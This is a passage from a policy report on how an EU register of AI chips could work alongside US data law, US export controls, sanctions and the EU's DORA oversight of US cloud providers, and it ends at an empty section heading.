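France's health data platform shows how long a temporary hosting choice can last. The platform, created in 2019, uses Microsoft's Azure cloud, which was supposed to host the data for two years. A French alternative appeared to meet the security requirements but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer, according to the Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. Six years after the launch, a move to a provider immune from foreign law still seemed distant, and the senators called the original choice a clear error. A chip register would be a much smaller database, so the EU could easily keep it on its own machines from the start.

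US access to a register of chips could make companies less willing to report, though it would not in itself make the count wrong. A European neocloud might resist naming its customers if it expected the US government to obtain the list.

### Whether US law could stop a provider from reporting

No general US law appears to forbid a cloud provider from giving its hardware inventory to a European inspector. The Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose voluntarily, but it does not cover hardware inventories. For customer data, its limits depend on the type of record. A provider may not give a customer's content to a foreign government except in certain cases, such as with the customer's consent or under a CLOUD Act agreement. For other customer records, the Act restricts only disclosures made to "governmental entities", which it defines as American ones, so a provider could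 show usage logs to German inspectors without breaking this law.

A secrecy order might require a cloud provider to withhold log entries that would reveal that US agencies had copied a customer's data. Contracts for classified work could also restrict what the provider discloses about servers the US government uses. A register limited to the number, model and location of accelerators would avoid most of these conflicts.

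The United States could also introduce new restrictions on what companies send abroad. Justice Department rules already limit the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to certain countries, including China and Russia. These rules don't apply to an EU hardware count, but they show that the US government is willing to impose such controls.

Political pressure may come before any new law. At the 2026 hearing, Latombe described a diplomatic cable in which Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called for opposition to new European regulation. Geraud de Lescazes of Google, asked whether the company had acted on the cable, answered that Google was an economic actor, not an agent of the government.

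For now, commercial reluctance may be a bigger obstacle than American law. Chatelain asked the companies how many data centres they used in France and how much power these needed. Google said its Paris region occupied three co-location sites, AWS counted 15 co-located data centres, and Microsoft said it leased its space. None gave a power figure, and none cited US law as the reason. For a planned site near Châteauroux, Google said it had promised to tell local residents first. The inquiry asked for written answers to its remaining questions, so the companies may have provided more later.

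All three companies lease their French sites, so a legal duty to report chips would have to apply to them directly, not only to their landlords. Current US data law would give them little excuse to refuse.

### What customer-held keys can protect

The providers' main technical defence against foreign demands is encryption with keys that only the customer holds. A provider that receives a US order can then hand over only data that nobody can read without the customer's key. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the inquiry that Microsoft encrypts all data in storage and in transit. Customers can keep their own key, but if they lose it they can no longer read their data.

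Encryption strongly protects stored files from US legal demands if the provider has never had the key. A US judge cannot obtain the key from that provider, and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt the data they hold.

Protecting data during computation is harder because a chip has to work on readable data to train a model. "Confidential computing" reduces the exposure by keeping the data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The system also checks the software before releasing the decryption key. AWS similarly says that Nitro, its hardware security system, prevents AWS staff from accessing customers' data.

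Customers still have to trust the provider's hardware and software updates. They also have to choose the stronger protection, because AWS manages the encryption keys by default. Neither Limantour nor Julien Lépine, AWS's representative in France, knew what proportion of customers used the most protective options. De Bilbao's claim that the chance of disclosure is practically zero may be true for customers that use all the safeguards, but it does not apply to every customer.

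Encryption gives much less protection to the records that a compute account needs. A provider has to know which customer is using which machines so that it can allocate them and bill the customer. Lépine said that AWS charges for some services by the millisecond, which requires detailed logs. The customer's encryption key cannot hide those logs from the provider that produces them, and it has no effect on the provider's inventory of chips.

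Stronger encryption would also make a European inspector's work harder. If the French developer hid its work from the provider, neither US nor German authorities could learn from the provider what the Frankfurt chips were computing. The inspector would have to ask the developer or find another way to check.

An EU accounting body could, however, protect its own files the same way. If it backed up the register on an American cloud, it could encrypt the file first and keep the key in its own building. If US authorities then ordered the provider to hand over the backup, they would receive a file they could not read.

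## US export controls and sanctions on computing in Europe

US export controls on AI chips continue to apply after a European company has bought and installed the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. US sanctions are separate rules that forbid American companies to deal with named people or organisations, so they can end a cloud service without affecting any chip.

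Export paperwork might give the US government more information about chips in Europe than the EU has. The EU might also be reluctant to punish an American company that refuses to report its compute, because the US could withhold chips or services.

### How the rules follow a chip

US export controls cover more than the first shipment. An "export" is a shipment of a chip out of the United States, a "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)" is a change of user or use within one foreign country. If a US provider moved a server from Frankfurt to Warsaw, the move would be a reexport under US law, even though EU law would treat it as free movement inside the single market.

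The rules can also cover chips that have never been in the United States. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant that is itself such a product. An Nvidia accelerator made in Taiwan can therefore be subject to US rules when it arrives in Germany.

Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the user and the use. Before November 2026, advanced GPUs needed a licence to be shipped to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one anywhere if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An ordinary delivery to the Frankfurt hall would have needed no licence, but the provider would have needed one to later sell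 the servers to a Chinese-owned company in the same hall, even if the chips stayed in place.

Exporters have to check who their customers are and keep export records for five years, which BIS can ask to see. But each exporter's records cover only its own shipments, and nobody has to add them up by country. American conditions on uranium also still apply after the material is exported, but Euratom keeps a ledger of them.

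### The caps for a company with a million chips

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have brought much of this information together. It required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies.

The top tier of the US AI Diffusion Rule consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Only ten EU states were in it: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 member states, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, were not.

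A cloud company from a top-tier country could apply to become a "Universal Verified End User", which let it send chips to approved data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to keep its computing power within geographic limits. For a US company with one million identical chips, the limits that BIS set come to:

| Limit | Share of computing power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
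| Least it must keep in the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Most it may place outside the top tier | 25% | 250,000 |
| Most it may place in any one country outside the top tier | 7% | 70,000 |

The company would have had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in top-tier countries, including the United States. That would have left at most 250,000 chips for all other countries, including India, Brazil and the 17 lower-tier EU states. The company could have placed 70,000 chips in Poland, but placing that many in each of the 17 states would have required 1.19 million.

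The limits applied to processing power, so counting chips would not have been enough to check compliance. Suppose half of the million chips were H100s and half were a newer model with four times the power. The company would have the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, and its Polish allowance would be 7% of that. It could fill the allowance with 175,000 H100s or 43,750 of the newer chips.

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies without approved status could together have bought up to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 if the country's government signed an arrangement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs would not have counted toward the cap. One approved American cloud company could therefore have installed more chips in Poland than all the unapproved buyers there combined.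 An EU gigafactory, with its planned minimum of 100,000 H100 equivalents, would have exceeded Poland's standard cap. Its operator could have avoided that cap by obtaining a separate national status, which allowed up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

### An account addressed to Washington

To show that it was within the limits, a company would have had to file a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" with BIS every 1 February and 1 August, covering its parent companies and subsidiaries. The report would have listed the types and quantities of chips bought, moved and installed, and the chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. This is close to the material balance that Euratom requires for uranium.

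Read literally, the awkward drafting left countries below the top tier out of the list of chips installed in each facility, so the list would have included Frankfurt but not Warsaw. A broader breakdown of the company's total computing power covered both. The company also had to give BIS the address of a new data centre 180 days before sending chips there, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its authorisation. It had to keep the supporting records for five years and cooperate with audits.

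This would have worked better for the Frankfurt hall than the EU's energy database. The owner of the chips had to apply for approved status, and a separate operator needed its own approval. The US provider would therefore have filed the return, rather than the German landlord.

European authorities would not have been entitled to a copy. They also could not have repeated the main calculation, because the 7% limit depends on a company's worldwide total, and a European register would cover only the part in Europe.

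### What replaced the rule

The companies never had to file these accounts, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before the requirements were due to apply (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). On the same day, BIS published guidance on preventing the diversion of chips and on their use to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

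In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case decisions on licence applications for some chips going to China. A draft reported in March would have tightened conditions elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a quick procedure in the draft for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and possibly accept inspections by US authorities. Anyone planning a cluster of 200,000 or more chips would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, with government talks on security assurances.

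A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 took effect on 19 November and formally removed the Diffusion Rule and its scheme for approved data centres from the regulations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule instead mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which implies about 16,000 TPP per chip.

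Suppose the French developer gives up its servers in Frankfurt and the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s there. The calculation is:

1,000 × 16,000 = 16 million TPP

The US provider would need a licence. If the subsidiary rented only 700 chips, the total would be 11.2 million and the provider would not need one. But the subsidiary could not avoid the rule by renting 400 chips in Frankfurt and 400 in Paris if the two sites worked as a single pool, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers".

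US law can now treat a change in how chips are used as a transfer that needs permission. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this new requirement can apply to chips already installed abroad. A count of installed chips would miss such a change.

The duty applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including data centre operators that did not import it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Sites run by American companies are not exempt. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

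The most useful provision for compute accounting is the duty to check customers. Suppliers must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks who owns or controls its customers, and they must keep records of that information. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A European data centre that wants more American chips therefore has a strong commercial reason to give its supplier information that it might withhold from a European register.

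It is unclear how much of this would survive in court. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised companies that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, which Congress has not passed. A judge might therefore accept the controls on shipping chips but reject those on renting out access to them.

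Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not ban American chips from data centres in allied countries. The rule introduces monthly reports on shipments to US-headquartered recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS can add countries to that list. If it added an EU member, the United States would start receiving regular records of the chips American companies were installing there.

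### Bills to locate exported chips

Congress is considering a more direct method, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 covers chips sent "to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), which would include chips in Germany. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to introduce the requirement.

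The mechanism could be a signal from the chip that helps to verify its location, a statement by the company, or an inspection. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits. A company that knew when an inspector was coming could move chips into or out of the building beforehand. The objection is sound, and it would also apply to a European inspectorate.

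The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

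The Senate has included the bill and two others in its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips. The Match Act would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, which would directly affect the Netherlands, where the equipment maker ASML is based.

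All three measures were still pending on 3 December 2026. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65%.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it might not produce a record of where Europe's chips are. A company could comply by doing audits and reporting only the chips that had gone missing. Much would depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose and whether the results went to BIS or stayed with the exporter.

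### What Washington probably knows

The US government probably has no complete count of the chips in American-run data centres in Europe. The Diffusion Rule would have provided most of that count. Ordinary deliveries to Europe mostly need no licence, so there are few licence records to count from. Export declarations are also incomplete, because a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Frankfurt does not pass through US customs.

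American officials could count computing hardware in Europe by asking exporters for sales and customer records and by subpoenaing providers' inventories. A few large requests to Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably cover much of the European stock within months. The European Commission currently has no equivalent power.

US law would probably allow some sharing with the European Commission. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects licence applications and similar information from public release, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. A confidential exchange seems possible, but the EU could not insist on one. National totals would be easier to share than customers' names, which companies would regard as trade secrets and American agencies might want for investigations.

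American figures would also be a limited check on European ones, because a provider could send the same incorrect inventory to BIS and to a European register. Comparing the two would still catch a provider that reported different inventories to each. Nvidia's sales records would be a better check, because Nvidia keeps them independently of the provider.

The EU has already made a political commitment that could support such an exchange. In a joint statement on trade with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, so that technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

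The statement records intentions and does not create a register, but a European count that could identify missing chips would be a natural way to carry out the security commitment. Washington would also have a reason to want that count to be accurate, as it does with Euratom's. The Commission could equally meet the commitment by copying the American customer checks, which would not show how many chips Europe has.

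The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* lists the unpredictability of US policy and the lack of a unified European position on China among the obstacles to cooperation. In November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition in Europe to an American initiative. At the end of that month, Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) covered the EU's objections to US efforts to impose American chip restrictions on China on the bloc. It would be harder to agree on a shared chip account if Europeans saw it as part of the same campaign.

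### When an American company withdraws a service

In the best-known European case, the United States imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of American and Israeli nationals. The Associated Press, citing court staff, reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

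Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different account, saying that the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services.

In both versions of events, Khan lost his access and the court as a whole kept its services. They differ on who was responsible, and neither Microsoft nor the court has published enough to show whether Microsoft closed the account itself or the court did so to protect its wider contract. The difference may matter little in practice to a European institution, because US sanctions would have been the cause either way.

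EU sanctions can also lead an American provider to cut off a customer outside the EU. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

The largest later case came in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced AI models. The order applied even to citizens of allied countries, according to Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*. Anthropic announced that it would abruptly disable the models. A Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the episode another illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty.

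The June order came much closer to a general denial of service than the case of Khan's email account did, because it applied to people based on their nationality rather than their conduct. But it did not remove any hardware, so if some of the models ran on servers in Europe, a register of chips would have shown no loss of capacity.

### Whether the threat would deter enforcement

There is good evidence that the United States has put pressure on the EU over its digital regulation. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, suggested that lower steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on the EU relaxing its digital rules, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. The Trump administration also threatened tariffs, economic sanctions and an entry ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, as Інше ТВ's *ЄС готує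 закони для зменшення залежності від іноземних техгігантів у 2026 році* (2026) reports. The EU has also promised to buy chips, and the Atlantic Council describes such commitments as designed to avoid higher tariffs and export controls.

There is no public evidence that the United States has threatened to withhold chips or cloud services over a European reporting duty, or that the Commission has dropped such a duty for fear of that response. The clearest concession on data centre reporting is the confidentiality clause in the energy database, and the documented pressure for it came from company lobbying. The claim that dependence on American chips already prevents the EU from demanding figures is therefore conjecture, though the worry is reasonable.

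The EU has also continued to penalise American companies, fining three large platform companies a total of €3.65 billion in 2025, according to Mondaq. These cases concerned how the companies make money, which gives them more reason to fight than an annual list of chips would.

The strength of the threat depends on what the United States would withhold. If the EU's computing capacity were growing by 20% a year and chip deliveries stopped for a year, existing chips would keep working, but capacity would end the year about 17% below plan (100 units instead of 120). A shutdown of American cloud services would be far worse, because US companies probably run between 50% and 85% of the EU's AI chips, and their customers would lose access immediately.

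Both measures would also harm the United States. Nvidia would lose sales, and the cloud companies would lose revenue and the trust of customers who might never return. The EU could retaliate, since European companies supply equipment that the chip industry needs. The US government seems unlikely to accept this harm to prevent a confidential count of hardware. Tariffs or entry bans would do the United States less harm and are closer to what it has already threatened.

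The danger grows if a dispute escalates. A request for a return places little burden on the provider, but the US government would see a large fine for refusing as similar to the fines it already calls discriminatory, and closing a data hall would provoke a serious response. The Commission might therefore enforce the duty against small operators but hesitate to enforce it against the three companies whose returns matter most. Parliament and the Council could reduce that risk by writing fixed, gradually rising penalties into the law, so that officials would not have to decide on each one during a trade dispute.

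Under its new rule, the United States expects data centres in Europe to explain who their customers are if they want American chips, so it would be hard to argue in principle that a European authority may not ask how many of those chips there are. The trade minister of Malaysia, one of the five countries on the rule's licence list, said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

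## EU financial supervision of US cloud providers

The EU already directly supervises the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in one sector, finance, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). This regulation has applied since 17 January 2025 and aims to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms working when their technology fails. DORA supervisors do not count chips, but they can demand documents from a US-controlled company, enter its European premises and fine it if it refuses. A compute accounting body would need all of these powers.

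Three EU agencies, known together as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), carry out this supervision: the European Banking Authority (EBA) for banks, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for investment firms and markets, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority for insurers and pension funds. They supervise technology providers through a single joint directorate, according to the EBA's *DORA oversight* page.

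### From bank contracts to a list of providers

Supervision begins with the providers' customers. Article 28 of DORA (EUR-Lex) requires financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. They must mark which contracts support "critical or important functions", report on new contracts at least once a year, and give their supervisor the full register on request. The definition of ICT services, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, includes hardware as a service, so a bank that rents accelerators would have to register the contract.

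If a German bank ran its payment system on the US provider's servers in the Frankfurt hall, the bank's register would show that it depends on this provider for a critical function. The contract must name the regions or countries where the provider delivers the service and processes the data, and the provider must warn the bank before changing them. The contract doesn't have to name the building or give the number of servers.

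The ESAs use the registers to identify providers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they collected the data, assessed the providers with national authorities, then notified those they considered critical and heard their objections. DORA gives a provider six weeks to respond.

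The ESAs have to consider how many financial firms use a provider, how large those firms are, whether they need it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They count indirect use through subcontractors. They also assess a corporate group as a whole, so a provider can't escape designation by dividing its contracts among subsidiaries.

DORA then makes one of the three agencies the provider's "lead overseer", choosing the agency whose sector has the most assets among the provider's customers. If a provider served banks with €10 trillion in assets, insurers with €3 trillion and investment firms with €1 trillion, the EBA would lead. The EBA became lead overseer for every provider on the first list, according to the ESAs' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026).

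### The 19 designated companies

The ESAs published that list on 18 November 2025. It has 19 names, which PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* sets out in full:

| Type of company | Names on the list |
|---|---|
| European company in a US group | Amazon Web Services EMEA Sarl, Equinix (EMEA) B.V., Google Cloud EMEA Limited, InterXion HeadQuarters B.V., Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Oracle Nederland B.V. |
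| US company | Bloomberg L.P., Fidelity National Information Services, IBM, Kyndryl |
| Company in a group based elsewhere | Accenture, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, LSEG Data and Risk, NTT DATA, Orange, SAP, Tata Consultancy Services |

Ten of the 19 therefore belong to American groups. Two of these, Equinix and InterXion, mainly rent out data centre space, so the EBA can supervise both the landlord of a data centre and the cloud company that rents space there. The EU's energy database often records only the landlord.

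None of the companies publicly objected to the list. Google Cloud welcomed its designation, Microsoft promised to comply with Europe's resilience laws, and AWS said it had been preparing, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that some banks' risk managers were unsure how far the list would reach into the United States.

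### What the lead overseer can demand

The lead overseer can ask a provider for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The provider may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. It must answer a formal decision within a set time. The decision can cover contracts, operational documents, audit reports and anything else the overseer needs for its work.

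The overseer's staff can also examine and copy records, and summon the provider's representatives to explain them. Inspectors may enter offices, operation centres and other business premises, and inspect the systems, networks and devices used to serve financial firms. They normally give reasonable notice but can arrive unannounced if a warning would make the visit ineffective, an exception that a chip inspectorate would also need.

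These powers would not let the EBA take a census of AI chips. Its task is to assess the risks that a provider's technology poses to financial firms, mainly in services that support their critical functions. The assessment covers the availability and scalability of those services, so the EBA could reasonably ask whether the Frankfurt region has enough spare servers to take over the banks' work if another region fails, but it would struggle to justify asking how many accelerators the French developer rents there.

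If a provider disobeys a formal demand for information or resists an inspection, the overseer must wait at least 30 days and then impose a daily penalty. The maximum is 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, and the penalty can run for no more than six months. For a provider with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the most it could pay is:

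€1 million a day × 182 days = €182 million

That is about 0.5% of annual turnover, compared with a maximum of 4% for breaches of the EU's privacy law, so a provider with a strong reason to keep information secret might choose to pay.

The actual maximum could be much lower, because DORA bases the penalty on the critical provider's turnover and does not mention its group. The listed provider is AWS EMEA Sarl, not Amazon. If a designated subsidiary had a tenth of the turnover in the example, its maximum penalty would be about €18 million. The EBA might argue that the whole group's turnover counts, but a court could disagree, so a compute law should specify whose turnover applies.

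### Records and premises outside the EU

DORA also bars financial firms from using a critical provider from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation. For the first providers designated, that period ended in about November 2026. Because the duty falls on financial firms, a provider without a subsidiary would lose them as customers instead of paying a fine. The rule changed little for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose designated companies are already in Luxembourg and Ireland.

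A subsidiary gives the overseer someone to deal with in Europe and, usually, assets to enforce a penalty against. But DORA doesn't require the subsidiary to own the servers, employ the engineers who run them or hold a copy of the hardware inventory. A US provider could satisfy DORA with a contracts office in Dublin while keeping its records in Seattle. Euratom's rule for foreign-controlled plants is stricter because it makes local management responsible for every reporting duty.

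Article 36 lets the overseer inspect premises outside the EU if it can't do its job through the subsidiary or at European sites. The visit must be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms. The provider must also consent, and the relevant authority of the host country must have been officially notified and not have objected. Either Amazon or the US authorities could stop an inspection in Seattle. Even if both agreed to it, inspectors could enter the building, copy records and interview people willing to talk, but they could not seal rooms or summon staff as they can in Europe.

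The overseer could instead order the provider to send the records, since the article on information requests doesn't limit such requests to documents kept in Europe. That would probably produce a hardware inventory. But without access to the systems that generated the inventory, European officials would find it hard to tell whether the provider had left anything out.

The article on foreign inspections covers any premises owned "or used in any way" by a provider to serve EU financial firms, whereas the article on inspections inside the EU covers only the provider's own premises, land or property. The US provider in Frankfurt might argue that the leased hall belongs to its landlord. A compute law could prevent this argument by using the broader wording for all inspections.

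DORA requires the ESAs to make cooperation arrangements with foreign authorities to ease inspections abroad. On 12 January 2026 they signed one with the Bank of England and two other British regulators. According to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*, it provides for exchanging incident reports and oversight plans, and for advance notice of on-site inspections. Most of it applies only to providers that both sides have designated. According to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, the UK had designated none when the arrangement was signed but had designated nine by November, including Bloomberg, which is also on the EU's list.

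This cooperation is relatively easy because both sides want to inspect the same companies for the same reason. The United States would have less reason to admit European officials who wanted to count chips, unless it planned to use the results itself.

If the overseer can't inspect a site abroad, it must work from the facts and documents it has, record what it couldn't check, and account for the consequences in its recommendations.

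### Pressure through the banks

When the overseer wants a provider to change how it works, it issues a non-binding recommendation. Suppose the EBA finds that only engineers in Seattle can restart the Frankfurt servers and wants the provider to train a second team in Europe. The EBA must first give the provider 30 days to explain how the change would affect customers outside finance. Once the EBA has issued the recommendation, the provider has 60 days to accept it or explain why it won't. If the provider doesn't reply or gives a poor explanation, the EBA must normally name it publicly, but it can't fine the provider for refusing to train the team.

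Only the provider's customers can be ordered to act. Their supervisors tell them about the risk, and they have to take it into account. The European Central Bank supervises the largest euro area banks and, according to Libnanews' *Banks*, has said that it will pass on the risks identified in recommendations. National authorities supervise most other firms. If a bank doesn't deal with the risk, its supervisor can warn it and, as a last resort, order it to stop using the service until the provider has fixed the problem, or to end the contract.

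A suspension would be drastic, because supervisors who ordered dozens of banks to stop using a hyperscaler could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is supposed to prevent. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 affected several European financial firms for hours, and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them, or roughly 980, came from failures at outside providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*.

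The law reduces this problem by requiring firms to keep tested exit plans for services that support critical functions. Supervisors must also give firms time to carry out those plans, so the threat of suspension is only as credible as the plans. The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 include a review of how much banks depend on cloud providers and whether they could keep operating if a supplier failed. The review should show whether large banks could leave their providers.

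### The first year of oversight

The ESAs (2025) planned to carry out the first complete cycle of supervision in 2026, with a risk assessment and an annual plan for each provider. By the end of 2025, they had set up joint examination teams with national authorities and prepared draft plans. They were also preparing to charge the providers fees, which must cover the full cost of supervision and be proportionate to each provider's turnover. The EU could fund a chip register in the same way.

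Supervision has produced few public results so far. PwC Legal (2026) reported in July that the ESAs had taken no enforcement action against a provider, and expected the real test to come when recommendations forced financial firms to rewrite their contracts. There is no public evidence of a later penalty, or of a provider refusing a demand.

The lack of disputes is weak evidence that the companies will cooperate with difficult demands. The overseer normally has to publish penalties, but not information requests or recommendations, so a provider could have resisted for weeks without outsiders knowing. The EBA may also not yet have asked for anything a provider wanted to withhold.

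Verena Ross, then chair of ESMA, said in April 2026 that European and national authorities had to build up their expertise to oversee critical providers, according to CNA's *Europe’s markets watchdog warns cyber threats are growing*. A new chip inspectorate would probably also need time to build expertise, even if Parliament and the Council gave it strong powers from the start.

AI developers may come under this supervision next. On 31 July 2026, the ESAs addressed a statement on the risks of advanced AI models to financial firms, but it created no new duties for AI companies, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. In December, Marc Andries, the ESAs' joint oversight director, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future. He gave no timetable, and the ESAs designated no AI developer at their conference in Paris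 on 2 December, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

Designating an AI developer could produce some information about compute, because the overseer can examine a provider's subcontractors. If OpenAI were designated, the EBA could ask which cloud companies run the models that European banks use, but it would have little reason to ask how many chips each company has.

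### What a chip register could use

Financial firms' contract registers would be of little use for counting chips. They leave out the French developer in Frankfurt, which is not a financial firm, and any chips that a technology company uses for itself. A bank's contract for an AI service also doesn't show whether the provider runs it on ten accelerators or 10,000, and two banks may share the same accelerators. But the registers could help find missing operators. If several banks had contracts to rent computing from a neocloud that had never reported to the chip register, the accounting body would have good reason to investigate. It would need a legal right to see the contract registers.

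The pressure that supervisors can put on cloud providers through banks would be even harder to reproduce. A bank needs a licence and must obey its supervisor, but an AI developer can rent accelerators without having a licence or a supervisor. No European supervisor has a general power to order AI developers to leave a cloud provider because the provider has not reported its chips. Most developers also have no legal duty to plan for a move, so such an order could stop their work.

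But counting chips requires less of this pressure than financial supervision does. Supervisors rely on the banks mainly to make a provider change how it works, while for a register the provider only has to supply accurate information and admit inspectors. DORA lets the overseer penalise the provider directly for refusing to do either. The EU could write similar powers into a compute law without finding a substitute for the banks.

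The six-month limit on penalties would be a more serious weakness in a compute law than it is in DORA. If a provider keeps resisting an inspection under DORA, financial supervisors can threaten to make its customers end their contracts. Regulators enforcing a chip register could not make that threat, so penalties should continue until the provider complies and be based on the whole group's worldwide turnover.

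The ESAs' focus on a few providers would also need some adjustment for chip inspections. The ESAs directly supervise only 19 providers, although about 19,000 financial firms are subject to DORA, judging from the reported average of 0.18 major incidents per firm. A chip inspectorate could similarly visit the largest operators most often, but it would have to select them by the number of accelerators they run, since a neocloud with few financial customers may have more AI chips than a company on DORA's list. Smaller operators would still have to report, or their chips would be missing from the register.

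DORA's rule on blocked foreign inspections would be the easiest to apply to compute accounting. If a US provider declared 8,000 H100s in Frankfurt but refused access to its inventory system in Seattle, the accounting body could publish the total for Germany and note how many chips it could not fully check. Planners could still use the total, and inspectors verifying an international agreement would know which declarations needed more evidence.

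## The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would make the Commission responsible for measuring the computing capacity available in the EU. The act would also grade cloud services by how well they protect public customers from foreign governments. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on both parts.

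The clause on measuring capacity gives the Commission no way to obtain figures from operators. The audits behind the grades would collect lists of servers, invoices and delivery notes, but only from some providers and for a purpose other than compute accounting.

### One paragraph on measuring capacity

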